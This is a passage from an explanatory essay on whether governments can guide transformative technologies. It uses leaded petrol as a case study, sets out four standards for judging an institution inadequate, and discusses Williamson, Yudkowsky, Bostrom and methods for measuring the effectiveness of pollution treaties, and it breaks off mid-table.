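# Can Governments Guide Transformative Technologies? Institutional Capacity and How to Judge It

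## What guiding a technology requires of a government

Technology governance is how governments, businesses and other organisations steer a technology's development and use. Only governments can make rules that bind everyone in a territory. They license medicines, limit car emissions, pay for research and negotiate treaties on weapons. People have long disputed whether governments can be as effective with the most powerful technologies, such as nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

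An institution is a lasting set of rules and the people and bodies that make and apply them. Examples include a parliament, a health agency, a court, and a treaty with its inspectors. A transformative technology is one that changes how a large part of society works, as electricity did, or how much damage a small group can do, as nuclear weapons did. Both terms have borderline cases.

### What a state can do and what it wants to do

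In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout the territory. Mann uses the example of a Red Queen who can have anyone within reach beheaded. A modern democratic government cannot do that, but it can tax wages at source and enforce its rules within a day almost anywhere. The two kinds of power vary independently. Mann judged that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, despite their despotic power, mobilised their societies less fully in the Second World War than Britain did.

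Infrastructural power is close to what political scientists now call state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Mann added that democracies are strong against individuals and weaker groups but "feeble in relation to dominant groups", at least compared with most states in history. A large company whose product is in high demand can be such a group.

In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) started from Mann's infrastructural power and judged bureaucracies by their capacity and autonomy. Capacity means resources and the staff's professional skill. Autonomy is the freedom politicians leave to officials, and it shrinks as politicians issue more numerous and detailed orders. Fukuyama argued that more autonomy improves government up to a point, then makes it worse. Officials with too little are stuck between contradictory orders. The managers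 of Amtrak, the American passenger railway, cannot run it profitably while Congress makes them serve thinly used rural lines. Too much autonomy lets officials choose their own goals, as the German and Japanese militaries did before the world wars.

The best amount of discretion depends on capacity, since skilled staff can use wide discretion well and incompetent or corrupt staff need strict rules. Fukuyama offered his placement of particular countries only as a hypothesis, but the logic also applies to any agency that has to keep up with a changing technology. Such an agency needs discretion to adjust its rules in time and expertise to adjust them well. Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013) reported that several scholars replied that he focused too much on governments and ignored governance by private actors. That objection has some merit for new technologies, where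 companies often write the working rules themselves.

Capacity is different from political will, though the two are easily confused. Fukuyama gives the example of the United States, which raised far more tax during the two world wars than in peacetime. This shows that it had the capacity to do so, and that the lower peacetime level reflects what Americans want their government to do. Similarly, hiring more inspectors will not help where the legislature does not want to regulate. Good judgement is separate from both capacity and will, because a capable and determined government can still choose the wrong rule and enforce it effectively.

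### Four aims and six tasks

"Guiding" a technology can mean at least four things. A government may promote it, as the United Arab Emirates has done by spending heavily on AI chips and talent (Nagar and Eaves, 2026, *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*). It may slow the technology to gain time. It may redirect it towards a safer version, for instance by setting exhaust limits that only a new kind of car can meet. Or it may contain it, keeping it in certain hands or for certain uses, as states try to do with weapons-grade uranium. These aims require very different things of a government. For example, a subsidy can still do its job if it misses a third of the firms it was meant for, but a single leak may defeat containment.

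Whatever the aim, a government has up to six tasks:

1. Notice. Someone in government learns that the technology exists and may matter.
2. Understand. Officials find out what it does, to whom, and what could take its place.
3. Decide. Someone with the authority to do so chooses an aim and a rule.
4. Enforce. The people who make or use the technology actually follow the rule.
5. Revise. Officials keep watching, and change the rule when the facts change.
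6. Agree. Governments settle terms with other states where effects cross borders, or where no state will hold back alone.

Doing one task well does not make up for failing at another. An agency that understands a danger perfectly can do little about it if it cannot issue an order. Even small weaknesses add up. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of managing each of the six tasks, and the chances were independent, it would manage all six only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). This figure is only an illustration, because real chances are not independent and someone outside government occasionally does a task for it.

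### Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

Leaded petrol is a modest technology compared with nuclear weapons, but its history involves all six tasks, and officials left written records of several of them. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped "knock", the faulty burning that limits an engine's power and can damage the engine. Lead was already a notorious poison. The historian William Kovarik (2005) reports in *Ethyl* that scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent the company warnings before the public controversy began, and that in 1922 the US Public Health Service asked whether the fuel might be a "serious menace to public health". Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that the company had considered the matter very seriously, though it had no experimental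 data. Sales began in February 1923.

So the government noticed the risk in good time but then failed to understand it, partly because it let the seller control the evidence. The federal Bureau of Mines tested exhaust fumes on animals under a contract that let General Motors control the results and when they were released. In October 1924 workers making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey went violently insane, and several died. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. The manufacturers suspended sales everywhere in May 1925, and the Surgeon General, who heads the Public Health Service, called a conference in Washington for 20 May.

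The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) lists Charles Kettering of General Motors as speaking directly after the officials. Kettering argued that only lead could prevent engine knock on the scale required. But Kovarik found that three years earlier Kettering had approved a technical paper in which his colleague Thomas Midgley named alcohol and benzene as known remedies for knock. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, thought the conference had exposed a bigger problem than lead. As he understood the law, the Surgeon General could neither permit nor forbid leaded petrol, and could not spend public money on an investigation without a special act of Congress. Henderson pointed out that the Bureau of Chemistry would have had full authority over petrol if it had been a food.

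The conference asked for an expert committee and a study at public expense. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) reported in January, in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. The committee acknowledged that it had studied few people for a short time and that wider use might create conditions "very different from those studied", and it said the investigation must not lapse. Kovarik, a critic of the industry, is harsher, arguing that the committee's estimate of public exposure rested on a company test in which most of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. The decision was provisional, whether or not one shares his view of the industry's motives. Conditional approval was defensible given the committee's data, but it depended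 on somebody enforcing the conditions and continuing the study.

The U.S. Public Health Service's *Report, Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959) gives the government's own account of the three decades after 1926. No state adopted the proposed regulations, apparently because the president of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, promised to follow them voluntarily. The usual limit of about 3 cubic centimetres per gallon came from commercial practice in the 1920s, not from health concerns. The studies urged in 1926 had never taken place. Meanwhile, annual American consumption of the additive had grown from about 700,000 pounds to a peak of 510 million in 1956.

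When Ethyl asked in 1958 to raise the ceiling, the Surgeon General still had no legal power over the lead content of petrol. He convened another committee, which regretted the missing studies and said a conclusive answer was impossible. It noted that some authorities thought Americans were already close to the tolerable limit, but accepted an increase to 4 cubic centimetres. Revision had failed more completely than any other task. Enforcement had more mixed results. The Service knew of no clinical lead poisoning in the manufacture or blending of the additive since 1926, although workers had died cleaning storage tanks, a job the rules did not cover. Voluntary compliance seems to have worked tolerably well where the companies' own plants and staff were at stake, but it did nothing about lead in the street.

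Robert Kehoe, a university professor who was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, produced most of the research in those years. He held that the body coped with lead below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. By the 1990s American health authorities were using 10 for children. Clair Patterson, a geochemist from outside the field, challenged Kehoe's view after trying to measure the age of the earth and repeatedly finding his samples contaminated with lead. In 1965 he published an estimate that the northern hemisphere's air held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead.

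Understanding of the hazard had begun to recover, but the decision to cut lead came partly from efforts to control other exhaust pollutants. In 1970 Congress ordered a 90 per cent cut in three of these, and the best means was the catalytic converter, which lead ruins. In 1973 the new Environmental Protection Agency, which had the legal authority that the Surgeon General had lacked, announced a gradual reduction of lead in petrol. Ethyl sued, and in 1974 a panel of federal judges struck down the rule as "arbitrary and capricious". The full court reversed that ruling in 1976, holding that the agency could act as a precaution without proof of actual harm. One of the lawyers later told Kovarik that none of the attorneys in the 1974 litigation had known about the 1920s controversy.

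After that, the regulatory process worked, and officials revised the rule more than once. Petrol contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead a gallon in 1973, and the limit fell to 0.1 grams on 1 January 1986. Average blood lead in young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, though petrol may not account for the whole fall. A ban on the remaining sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996, with exemptions for aircraft, racing cars, boats and farm machinery.

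The sixth task, agreement between states, lagged by decades. In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme and its partners began a campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). By then most of the obstacles were practical. UNEP says its staff paid for blood tests in Ghana and Kenya, refuted a rumour that unleaded fuel damaged engines, and brought in oil engineers to adapt African refineries. Sub-Saharan Africa phased out leaded petrol by 2006. The last manufacturer of the additive, Innospec, resisted, and in 2010 it pleaded guilty to bribing Indonesian and Iraqi officials. Algeria, the last country, stopped sales in July 2021. Agreement was still easier to reach on lead than it might be on other technologies, because a country that gave it up lost no advantage to its rivals. That is hardly true of weapons and may not be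 true of AI.

### The claim that institutions are inadequate

The general claim of inadequacy is that existing institutions cannot perform one or more of these tasks well enough, or soon enough, to keep the dangers of a powerful technology within tolerable bounds. Its best-known statement comes from the biologist Edward O. Wilson, in a public conversation with James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Wilson, Watson reflect on past* (2009). Wilson said that humanity has "paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology", and that the combination was approaching a point of crisis. Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson* records that just before this, Wilson had answered "Yes, if we are honest and smart" when the moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. People who repeat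 the line about institutions tend to leave that answer out.

The remark is too broad to test, since it names no institution and no task. Nagar and Eaves, two researchers at University College London, make a milder and more specific case about AI. They argue that law changes much more slowly than the technology, and that the technical information reaching many governments may be months or years out of date. They cite a 2024 study of deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people, in which American social media platforms took down those reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because only copyright had a specific law behind it. But Nagar and Eaves think governments can catch up, and they name the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, as an attempt to do so.

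The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing a capability and changing society with it are separate processes, and that the second takes decades because firms, professions and regulators change their habits slowly. If so, existing institutions have time to adapt, and drastic measures such as restricting who may possess the technology could do more harm than good. The argument looks weakest for harms that don't require wide adoption, such as a single group misusing a single system. Time alone is also not enough. American officials had 33 years between the two committees on leaded petrol and did not use them to find out what the fuel was doing to the public.

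Yet Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the same history in their favour, because ordinary legislation, an ordinary agency and an ordinary court removed the lead. Both sides can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether other institutions would have done better, or whether having none would have been worse. The record of events can't settle that disagreement. If Congress had taken Henderson's advice in 1925 and given the Surgeon General the powers over chemicals that the Bureau of Chemistry already had over food, the follow-up studies might have started in the 1920s. The Public Health Service performed badly compared with that possibility, but it did some good compared with a country with no health service, where nobody would have called the conference or drawn up the handling rules that the manufacturers followed.

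## Four standards for calling an institution inadequate

As with the Public Health Service, the verdict on any institution depends on the comparison, and people who call one inadequate often don't name the comparison they have in mind. There are at least four candidates:

- **No institution.** The outcome is worse than the no-institution baseline, meaning what would have happened if the institution had not existed.
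- **A perfect institution.** The outcome falls short of the perfect-institution benchmark, meaning what an ideal institution would have produced.
- **The best feasible alternative.** People could in fact have set up something better, given its costs and the politics of the time.
- **The danger itself.** The institution falls short of the hazard-set requirement, the performance that would keep a danger within tolerable limits, whether or not any institution can reach it.

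### One regulator judged four ways

Suppose a country has laboratories that study viruses capable of starting a pandemic, and a regulator that licenses and inspects them. The regulator reduces the chance of a catastrophic leak from 10 per cent a year to 1 per cent. Even at this lower rate, if the years are independent, the chance of fifty years without such a leak is 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or about 61 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 39 per cent of at least one.

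Reformers want to replace the regulator with a larger agency that would cut the annual risk to 0.9 per cent. Setting it up would take three years, during which the risk would rise to 3 per cent a year as inspectors changed jobs. The chance of a leak over the whole fifty years, including those three, would be about 40 per cent. Suppose nobody has a better proposal, and the country's citizens will tolerate a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in fifty years.

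| Standard | Chance of a leak in 50 years | The regulator, at 39% |
|---|---|---|
| No institution | Over 99% | Passes |
| Perfect institution | 0% | Fails |
| Best feasible alternative | 40% | Passes narrowly |
| Hazard-set requirement | 1% | Fails |

The regulator has removed nine-tenths of the annual risk, so its effectiveness score is 90 per cent on a scale from no institution (0) to a perfect one (100). To meet the hazard-set requirement, it would have to cut the annual risk to about 0.02 per cent, a fiftieth of the present figure. A campaigner who calls this regulator inadequate is right on two of the four standards, but abolishing it would raise the annual risk tenfold.

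### Comparing real institutions with each other

In a 1962 paper on how markets allocate resources to invention, the economist Kenneth Arrow compared the market with an ideal allocation and concluded that private firms would spend too little on research. Harold Demsetz objected to this comparison in *Information and Efficiency* (1969) and called it the "nirvana approach". Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* explains that people who reason this way look for gaps between the ideal and the real, and treat any gap as proof that the real arrangement is inefficient. This mistake is now called the nirvana fallacy. Demsetz wanted economists to compare real arrangements with each other instead.

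Demsetz thought the nirvana approach made three further errors more likely, and the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) lists them in his words. In "the grass is always greener" fallacy, people see one institution fail and assume that another would do better. In "the free lunch" fallacy, they treat costs that come with any arrangement as waste. In "the people could be different" fallacy, they blame an institution for problems that would disappear only if people were more honest or more careful. All three errors are easy to make when judging the laboratory regulator. For example, inspections cost money whoever carries them out, and technicians who fear punishment will hide small accidents from any inspector.

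According to a survey of institutional economics on FindLaw, Ronald Coase argued in 1964 that thinking about an optimal system can supply techniques of analysis, but that the relevant question is whether anyone can devise a feasible alternative. The fallacy can favour either side in politics. Someone who sees a safety agency make mistakes and infers that the market would do better without it has skipped the comparison, just as Arrow's followers might. Demsetz may have committed the fallacy too. Cole (2013), in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, charged him with analysing a single institution in his work on property rights while claiming to compare several.

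The legal scholar Neil Komesar turned the demand for comparison into a general method in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994). He argued that much writing on law and policy goes straight from the right goal to the right policy without considering which institution should pursue the goal. The main candidates are the market, the political process and the courts, all large, complex and imperfect. Comparative institutional analysis is a way to judge which of them would do a particular job least badly.

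Leaded petrol is an example. A driver who paid extra for unleaded fuel would have made the air slightly cleaner for everyone but gained very little personally, so the market was unlikely to remove the lead. The political process and the courts each failed at first and later helped to remove it. Anyone who says the political process failed would need to explain how buyers, judges or a differently organised political process could have removed the lead sooner.

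Shaffer (2013) added that such comparisons are uninformative unless someone studies how the institutions actually operate, including who has power within them. The Bureau of Mines, for instance, would look like an independent tester of leaded petrol to anyone who hadn't read its contract with General Motors.

### The cost of switching

Even a better institution may not be worth creating. Under the remediableness criterion in Oliver Williamson's 2009 Nobel lecture, an existing arrangement is "presumed to be efficient" if nobody can describe a feasible alternative and implement it with an expected net gain. "Feasible" rules out comparison with institutions that make and enforce decisions at no cost. Because the alternative must also be implemented, the costs of changing over count too.

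Williamson complained that policy analysts had a concept of market failure but no matching concept for the public sector. They could therefore find a flaw in a market and prescribe regulation as if it worked without friction. He also thought that governments often design their own agencies without properly comparing the feasible alternatives, and he gave the US Department of Homeland Security as a recent example.

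The laboratory regulator passes Williamson's test only because of the risks of replacing it. If both bodies could start from scratch, the new agency would have about a 36 per cent chance of a leak in fifty years, compared with 39 per cent for the old regulator. Three dangerous years of reorganisation more than cancel that advantage over fifty years. Over seventy years, the new agency would have a very slightly lower risk even with the reorganisation, so two people could agree about every risk and still disagree about whether to reform because they chose different time horizons.

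One objection is that this test excuses whatever exists. Every surviving institution has survived because it was difficult to replace, and this test counts that difficulty in its favour. Worse, the people who benefit from a bad institution can create the difficulty. If a company can tie up a proposed regulator in court for ten years, reform becomes harder and the existing arrangement starts to look efficient.

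Williamson replies that a critic can rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles to a better alternative are "unfair". Political obstacles are unfair if they have unacceptable origins, such as unfair discrimination. Among economic obstacles, money the incumbent has already spent on equipment may be a good reason to wait, but predatory behaviour is not.

This answers the crude version of the objection, but the argument now depends on what counts as fair, and Williamson offers examples and no general rule. It is unclear, for example, whether it was unfair for the Ethyl Corporation to challenge the lead rule in court, as it had a legal right to do. The criterion seems most useful for making reformers name their alternative and estimate the cost of putting it in place. It is much less useful for showing that the existing institution is good, especially where nobody has seriously looked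 for alternatives.

### Yudkowsky's "Inadequate Equilibria"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, came to the problem from outside academic economics. MIRI's *Announcing "Inadequate Equilibria"* presents his 2017 book as an attempt to extend the idea of efficient markets so that people can guess where a society will succeed or fail at a widely shared goal. The book distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse.

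A price is efficient if you can't predict which way it will move on average. Efficiency is relative to the observer, so a share price may be efficient relative to an ordinary investor but not to a company insider.

A market is inexploitable if you can't profit from its mistakes, even when you can see them. Yudkowsky imagines a town where 20,000 people wrongly believe that house prices can only go up, and 10,000 houses are for sale. Sceptics can refuse to buy, but they have no practical way to bet against an individual house, so prices stay too high.

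Yudkowsky calls a part of society adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken the obvious opportunities to do so at that price. This definition needs both a goal and a price, so calling a whole civilisation inadequate without giving either is vague.

He puts the causes of inadequacy into three groups:

1. The people who make the decision gain little from making it well, because the benefits go to others.
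2. The decision-makers can't reliably get the information they need, even though somebody else has it.
3. The system is stuck in a bad equilibrium. Everyone is responding sensibly to what everyone else does, and nobody can improve matters by changing course alone.

Yudkowsky's main example is newborn babies who must be fed through a vein because their bowels don't work. The standard American formula took its fat from soybean oil, and babies given it suffered liver and brain damage. The book quotes a trial in which 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 who were given fish oil after soybean oil had already damaged their livers. In 2012 only one American hospital could provide the fish oil formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

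His explanation includes all three causes. Researchers who ran a large confirming study would have received little credit for it, because journals and historians reward the first discovery. The public had no easy way to tell the warning from the many false alarms competing for its attention. Researchers couldn't simply ignore the journals' preferences, because universities hire people who publish in prestigious journals, and the journals keep their prestige partly because universities hire that way.

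Yudkowsky took the trial figures from a popular book, and he acknowledges that nobody had yet done a study large enough to produce scientific agreement. Even so, the example raises a difficulty for Williamson's criterion. If no one could have replaced the system at an acceptable cost, Williamson would presume it efficient, but Yudkowsky calls it inadequate because a cheap improvement went unused. They may agree on the facts, since Yudkowsky is describing what people could achieve if they coordinated, while Williamson is asking whether anyone can get them to do so.

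The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, described the book's central question as when anyone may justifiably act as if they know better than the leading experts. The three causes give an outsider limited help in judging whether an institution has really failed, because they are so common. Nearly every hospital, ministry and university has some decision-makers who don't benefit from their decisions, so a reader who already believes that an institution has failed can easily find a cause to blame.

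Yudkowsky concedes something close to this in *Living in an Inadequate World*, another chapter of the book. He expects that some readers will always find one of his causes at work and conclude that they have spotted an exploitable problem. He advises building an explicit theory of when systems fail and when they work, and adjusting one's judgement to match. That is sensible, but it doesn't give an outsider the missing facts. For example, a rule against selling unapproved infusions across state lines also keeps dangerous ones away from babies, and nobody can easily count the deaths it prevents.

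Outsiders' knowledge also goes out of date. Yudkowsky used to illustrate inadequacy with infections from the tubes that doctors place in large veins. These infections killed 60,000 American patients a year, although a five-item checklist could at least halve the number of infections. The failure was apparently real, but when he looked again in 2015, hospitals had begun to adopt such precautions and infections had fallen by 43 per cent.

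### The requirement set by the danger

An institution can beat every feasible alternative and still leave an intolerable risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives the best-known argument that this could happen to the world as a whole. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black ball in the urn, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

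1. Technological development will continue. Stopping it everywhere is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would be a catastrophe of its own.
2. If it continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".
3. Nobody can un-invent a technology, and narrower remedies such as secrecy, deterrence and restricted access to materials work only against some of the possible dangers.
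4. General protection would therefore take policing that can stop almost any individual, together with global governance that can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
5. Existing institutions have neither capacity, so if the second premise is true they fall short of what the danger requires.

The second premise is the hypothesis itself. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes before they happen, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", want to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

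Bostrom illustrates the danger with an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion using glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew this before physicists investigated. He also lists vulnerabilities that don't depend on malicious individuals. Two states might each be safe only by striking first, or billions of people might each do slightly harmful things that add up to disaster. Bostrom suggests that a race to build machine superintelligence could create a related problem, if a leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

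The calculation for the laboratory regulator also works with people in place of years. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. In a country of 50 million, one in a million is 50 people. If the police had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of them, the chance that at least one would succeed would again be about 39 per cent. A police force that good would be exceptional at preventing ordinary crimes, but far from adequate where a single success could kill billions.

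The figure of 39 per cent assumes that attempts are independent and the failure rate is known, but real rates are uncertain. If there is an even chance that the regulator's annual risk is zero or 2 per cent, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of a leak in fifty years drops to about 32 per cent. The difference hardly matters to a country that will tolerate only a 1 per cent chance, because both figures are far above that limit.

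Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It would also be hard to refute. If civilisation survives a dangerous invention, a defender can say that the world had "sufficiently" left the default condition, or that the black ball is still in the urn. For example, no terrorist group is believed to have owned a nuclear weapon, but that could be due to either effective safeguards or luck. A government can learn far more from evidence about a particular technology, such as how many people could misuse it and how much harm each could do, than from the general hypothesis.

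*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, questions Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls at random from an urn. Ćirković argues that new technologies grow out of existing ones, so researchers could map the possibilities in advance and find the dangerous ones. Bostrom partly allows for this when he suggests that the balls might have different textures that give clues to their colour. Ćirković presents mapping as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, and admits that it could count as more careful risk assessment. His argument that technology is always mappable seems optimistic, though, because a good map of nuclear physics in 1930 would have had to include a chain reaction that nobody had yet thought of.

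His other point matters more for the hazard-set requirement. He proposes that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalise a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after being persecuted in China's Cultural Revolution. If he is right, an institution that relied on oppressive surveillance could increase the number of people it had to stop. The main illustration is fictional, so the size of the effect is unknown.

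*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another critique, argues without claiming much confidence that worldwide surveillance could make totalitarianism permanent. Bostrom does discuss that risk, as one reader pointed out in reply to a harsher critique, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. He describes his argument as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and does not judge whether they would be desirable overall.

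### Matching the standard to the decision

To decide whether to abolish an institution, we should compare it with the no-institution baseline. The laboratory regulator's failure to meet the hazard-set requirement is not a reason to close it, because closing it would make the danger much greater. A reason to close it would be evidence that it had made leaks more common, perhaps by giving careless laboratories an official seal of approval.

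Deciding whether to reform an institution requires comparing it with the best feasible alternative, taking the changeover into account. Comparing it with a perfect institution can help people see where the losses are, but not which losses anyone can reduce. A legislature choosing between two inspection systems, for example, needs to know how each would perform with the staff, money and opponents it would actually have.

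The hazard-set requirement bears on whether to go ahead with the technology at all. If even the best feasible regulator leaves a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe and the public will accept only 1 per cent, better inspection will not close the gap, and delaying or restricting the research becomes a serious option. But the drawbacks of delay must also be weighed. Somebody has to enforce it, possibly in other countries too, and people lose any benefits the research would have brought in the meantime.

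The time also has to be useful. If nothing else changed, postponing the virus research for ten years would only postpone the same fifty years of risk. Bostrom argues for slowing particular technologies so that protective ones can arrive first, under a principle he calls differential technological development. The imaginary country might hold back the most dangerous experiments until it had better outbreak monitoring and air filtration, so that a leak would be less likely to become a pandemic.

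## Estimating what would have happened without the institution

The laboratory regulator in the example was easy to judge because the annual risk without it was set at 10 per cent. Evaluators of a real institution have to estimate that risk.

The claim that the Surgeon General's 1925 conference led manufacturers to adopt handling rules for leaded petrol implies that, without the conference, they would have adopted them later or not at all. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1991 that researchers who can't run experiments can't avoid counterfactuals, so they should be explicit and careful about them. Helm and Sprinz (1999) relied on his argument in a study of European pollution treaties and also quoted Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin's statement that "we can avoid counterfactuals only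 if we eschew all causal inference."

People who don't mention a counterfactual often assume that things would have stayed as they were. In a *Nature* commentary covered by Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argue that most environmental treaties have been ineffective and that the problems have grown. They may be right, but a problem can grow under a treaty and still end up smaller than it would have been without one. The same assumption can just as easily give a treaty too much credit. Sulphur pollution in Eastern Europe fell steeply in the decade after a 1985 treaty on it, but Helm and Sprinz point out that the region's economies collapsed in the same decade.

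Some counterfactuals are more credible than others. Tetlock and Belkin proposed six tests in 1996, which Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, list. Here they are applied to the suggestion that Congress could have given the Surgeon General legal power over chemicals in 1925:

1. Clarity. "Federal studies of leaded petrol would have begun by 1930" is clear enough to argue about. "Things would have gone better" is not.
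2. Logical consistency. The imagined change must fit the reasoning that follows from it. If Congress would have passed the law only during a much bigger public panic, the panic might have produced the studies without the law.
3. Historical consistency. The story should rewrite as little history as possible. Giving one official one new power rewrites less than putting a modern environmental agency into 1925.
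4. Theoretical consistency. The story should agree with well-supported theories, for instance about how companies respond to regulation.
5. Statistical consistency. It should also agree with known regularities, such as how often agencies use the powers they have.
6. Projectability. The reasoning should predict something else that people can check. If legal power was the missing ingredient, officials who had it over food should have followed up poisons in food more thoroughly.

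Hovi and colleagues think it is hard for a counterfactual to pass all six tests, and they would prioritize the first three, especially the rule about changing as little history as possible. The tests are better at eliminating bad counterfactuals than at choosing between good ones. A story in which the Surgeon General used the new power vigorously and one in which Ethyl's lawyers delayed its use for a decade could both pass.

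### How researchers estimate the baseline

Researchers have tried several methods on European sulphur pollution. Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which winds can carry for hundreds of kilometres before it acidifies lakes and soils, often in another country. In 1979 European and North American governments agreed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which mostly set out general principles. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required countries that ratified it to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993.

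The simplest method is to ask experts what would have happened without the institution. They may know things that no dataset contains, such as which minister was already planning to clean up the power stations. The method assumes that experts can imagine the alternative reasonably well and that they don't all err in the same direction. Averaging several answers reduces individual errors, but it can't correct a mistaken belief shared by everyone who worked on the treaty.

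Process tracing means following documents and decisions step by step to see whether the institution changed those decisions. The history of leaded petrol given earlier relies on this method. The method assumes that the surviving records show people's real reasons, and that nothing else would have led them to the same decision a little later. Helm and Sprinz object that it depends heavily on the researcher's judgement. They compared their results for sulphur with a qualitative study by Marc Levy. The two studies agreed that the treaties had a pronounced effect on Denmark and the Soviet Union, but disagreed about Portugal and Spain.

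Simulation replaces the historian's judgement with a model of how governments, or the atmosphere, behave. The researcher runs the model once with the institution and once without it. The assumptions are all explicit, which makes them easier to criticise, but the result can be no more reliable than those assumptions.

Researchers can also use countries that stayed out of a treaty as a comparison group. If members cut their emissions by 40 per cent and non-members by 20 per cent, the difference-in-differences estimate of the treaty's effect is a cut of 20 percentage points. This assumes that emissions in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the treaty.

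The synthetic control method relaxes that assumption. The researcher compares each member with a weighted average of non-members, choosing the weights so that its emissions match the member's before the treaty. The match must be close, nothing else important can have happened to the members alone, and the treaty must not have affected the non-members in the average. Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, points out that the first and last requirements conflict. Norway's neighbours are the countries most like it, but also the most likely to copy its policies or buy its cleaner equipment.

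Where there are no outsiders to compare with, a researcher can project the earlier trend forward and treat any departure from it as the effect. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption* takes this approach to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. It also separates the effect of the treaty from the effect of the measures in it, which people often confuse. There was already good evidence that many of these measures reduce smoking when countries adopt them, but that doesn't show that countries needed a treaty to adopt them.

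### A score for the European sulphur treaties

Helm and Sprinz wanted a single number for how well a regime had worked, meaning a treaty together with its rules and organisations. Their effectiveness score is:

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

- AP is actual performance, here the percentage by which countries cut their emissions.
- NR is the no-regime counterfactual, the cut they would have made anyway. It corresponds to the no-institution baseline.
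- CO is the collective optimum, the cut they would have made under a perfect regime. It corresponds to the perfect-institution benchmark.

The laboratory regulator's 90 per cent came from the same formula, though Helm and Sprinz write their scores as fractions of 1.

Helm and Sprinz estimated that 25 European countries would have made a cut of 41 per cent between 1980 and 1993 without the regime. The actual cut was 49 per cent and the optimal cut was 62 per cent, so the regime achieved 8 of a possible 21 percentage points. That gives a score of 0.38. The published score is 0.39, presumably because Helm and Sprinz used unrounded figures.

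The 41 per cent came from interviews. In ten countries, research teams questioned at least one senior expert each from government, environmental groups and universities. The authors put the same questions to one person with long experience of the regime and averaged any answers that differed. For the other fifteen countries, they had only that person's estimates.

Helm and Sprinz derived the optimum from the experts' baseline. They treated the baseline as a Nash equilibrium, in which each government does what is best for its own country given what the others do. Suppose a tonne of sulphur causes €40 of damage at home and €60 abroad. A government acting alone would spend up to €40 to prevent it, but one that counted everyone's losses would spend up to €100. Helm and Sprinz had no reliable figures for the damage, so they inferred them from the baseline. If the experts thought a country would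 have cut its emissions by 60 per cent on its own, the cost of the last tonne cut indicates how much its government cared about the damage at home. Helm and Sprinz then calculated the cuts that would minimise the total cost to all the countries.

The score is quite sensitive to these inputs:

| Assumption | Cut without the regime | Actual cut | Optimal cut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
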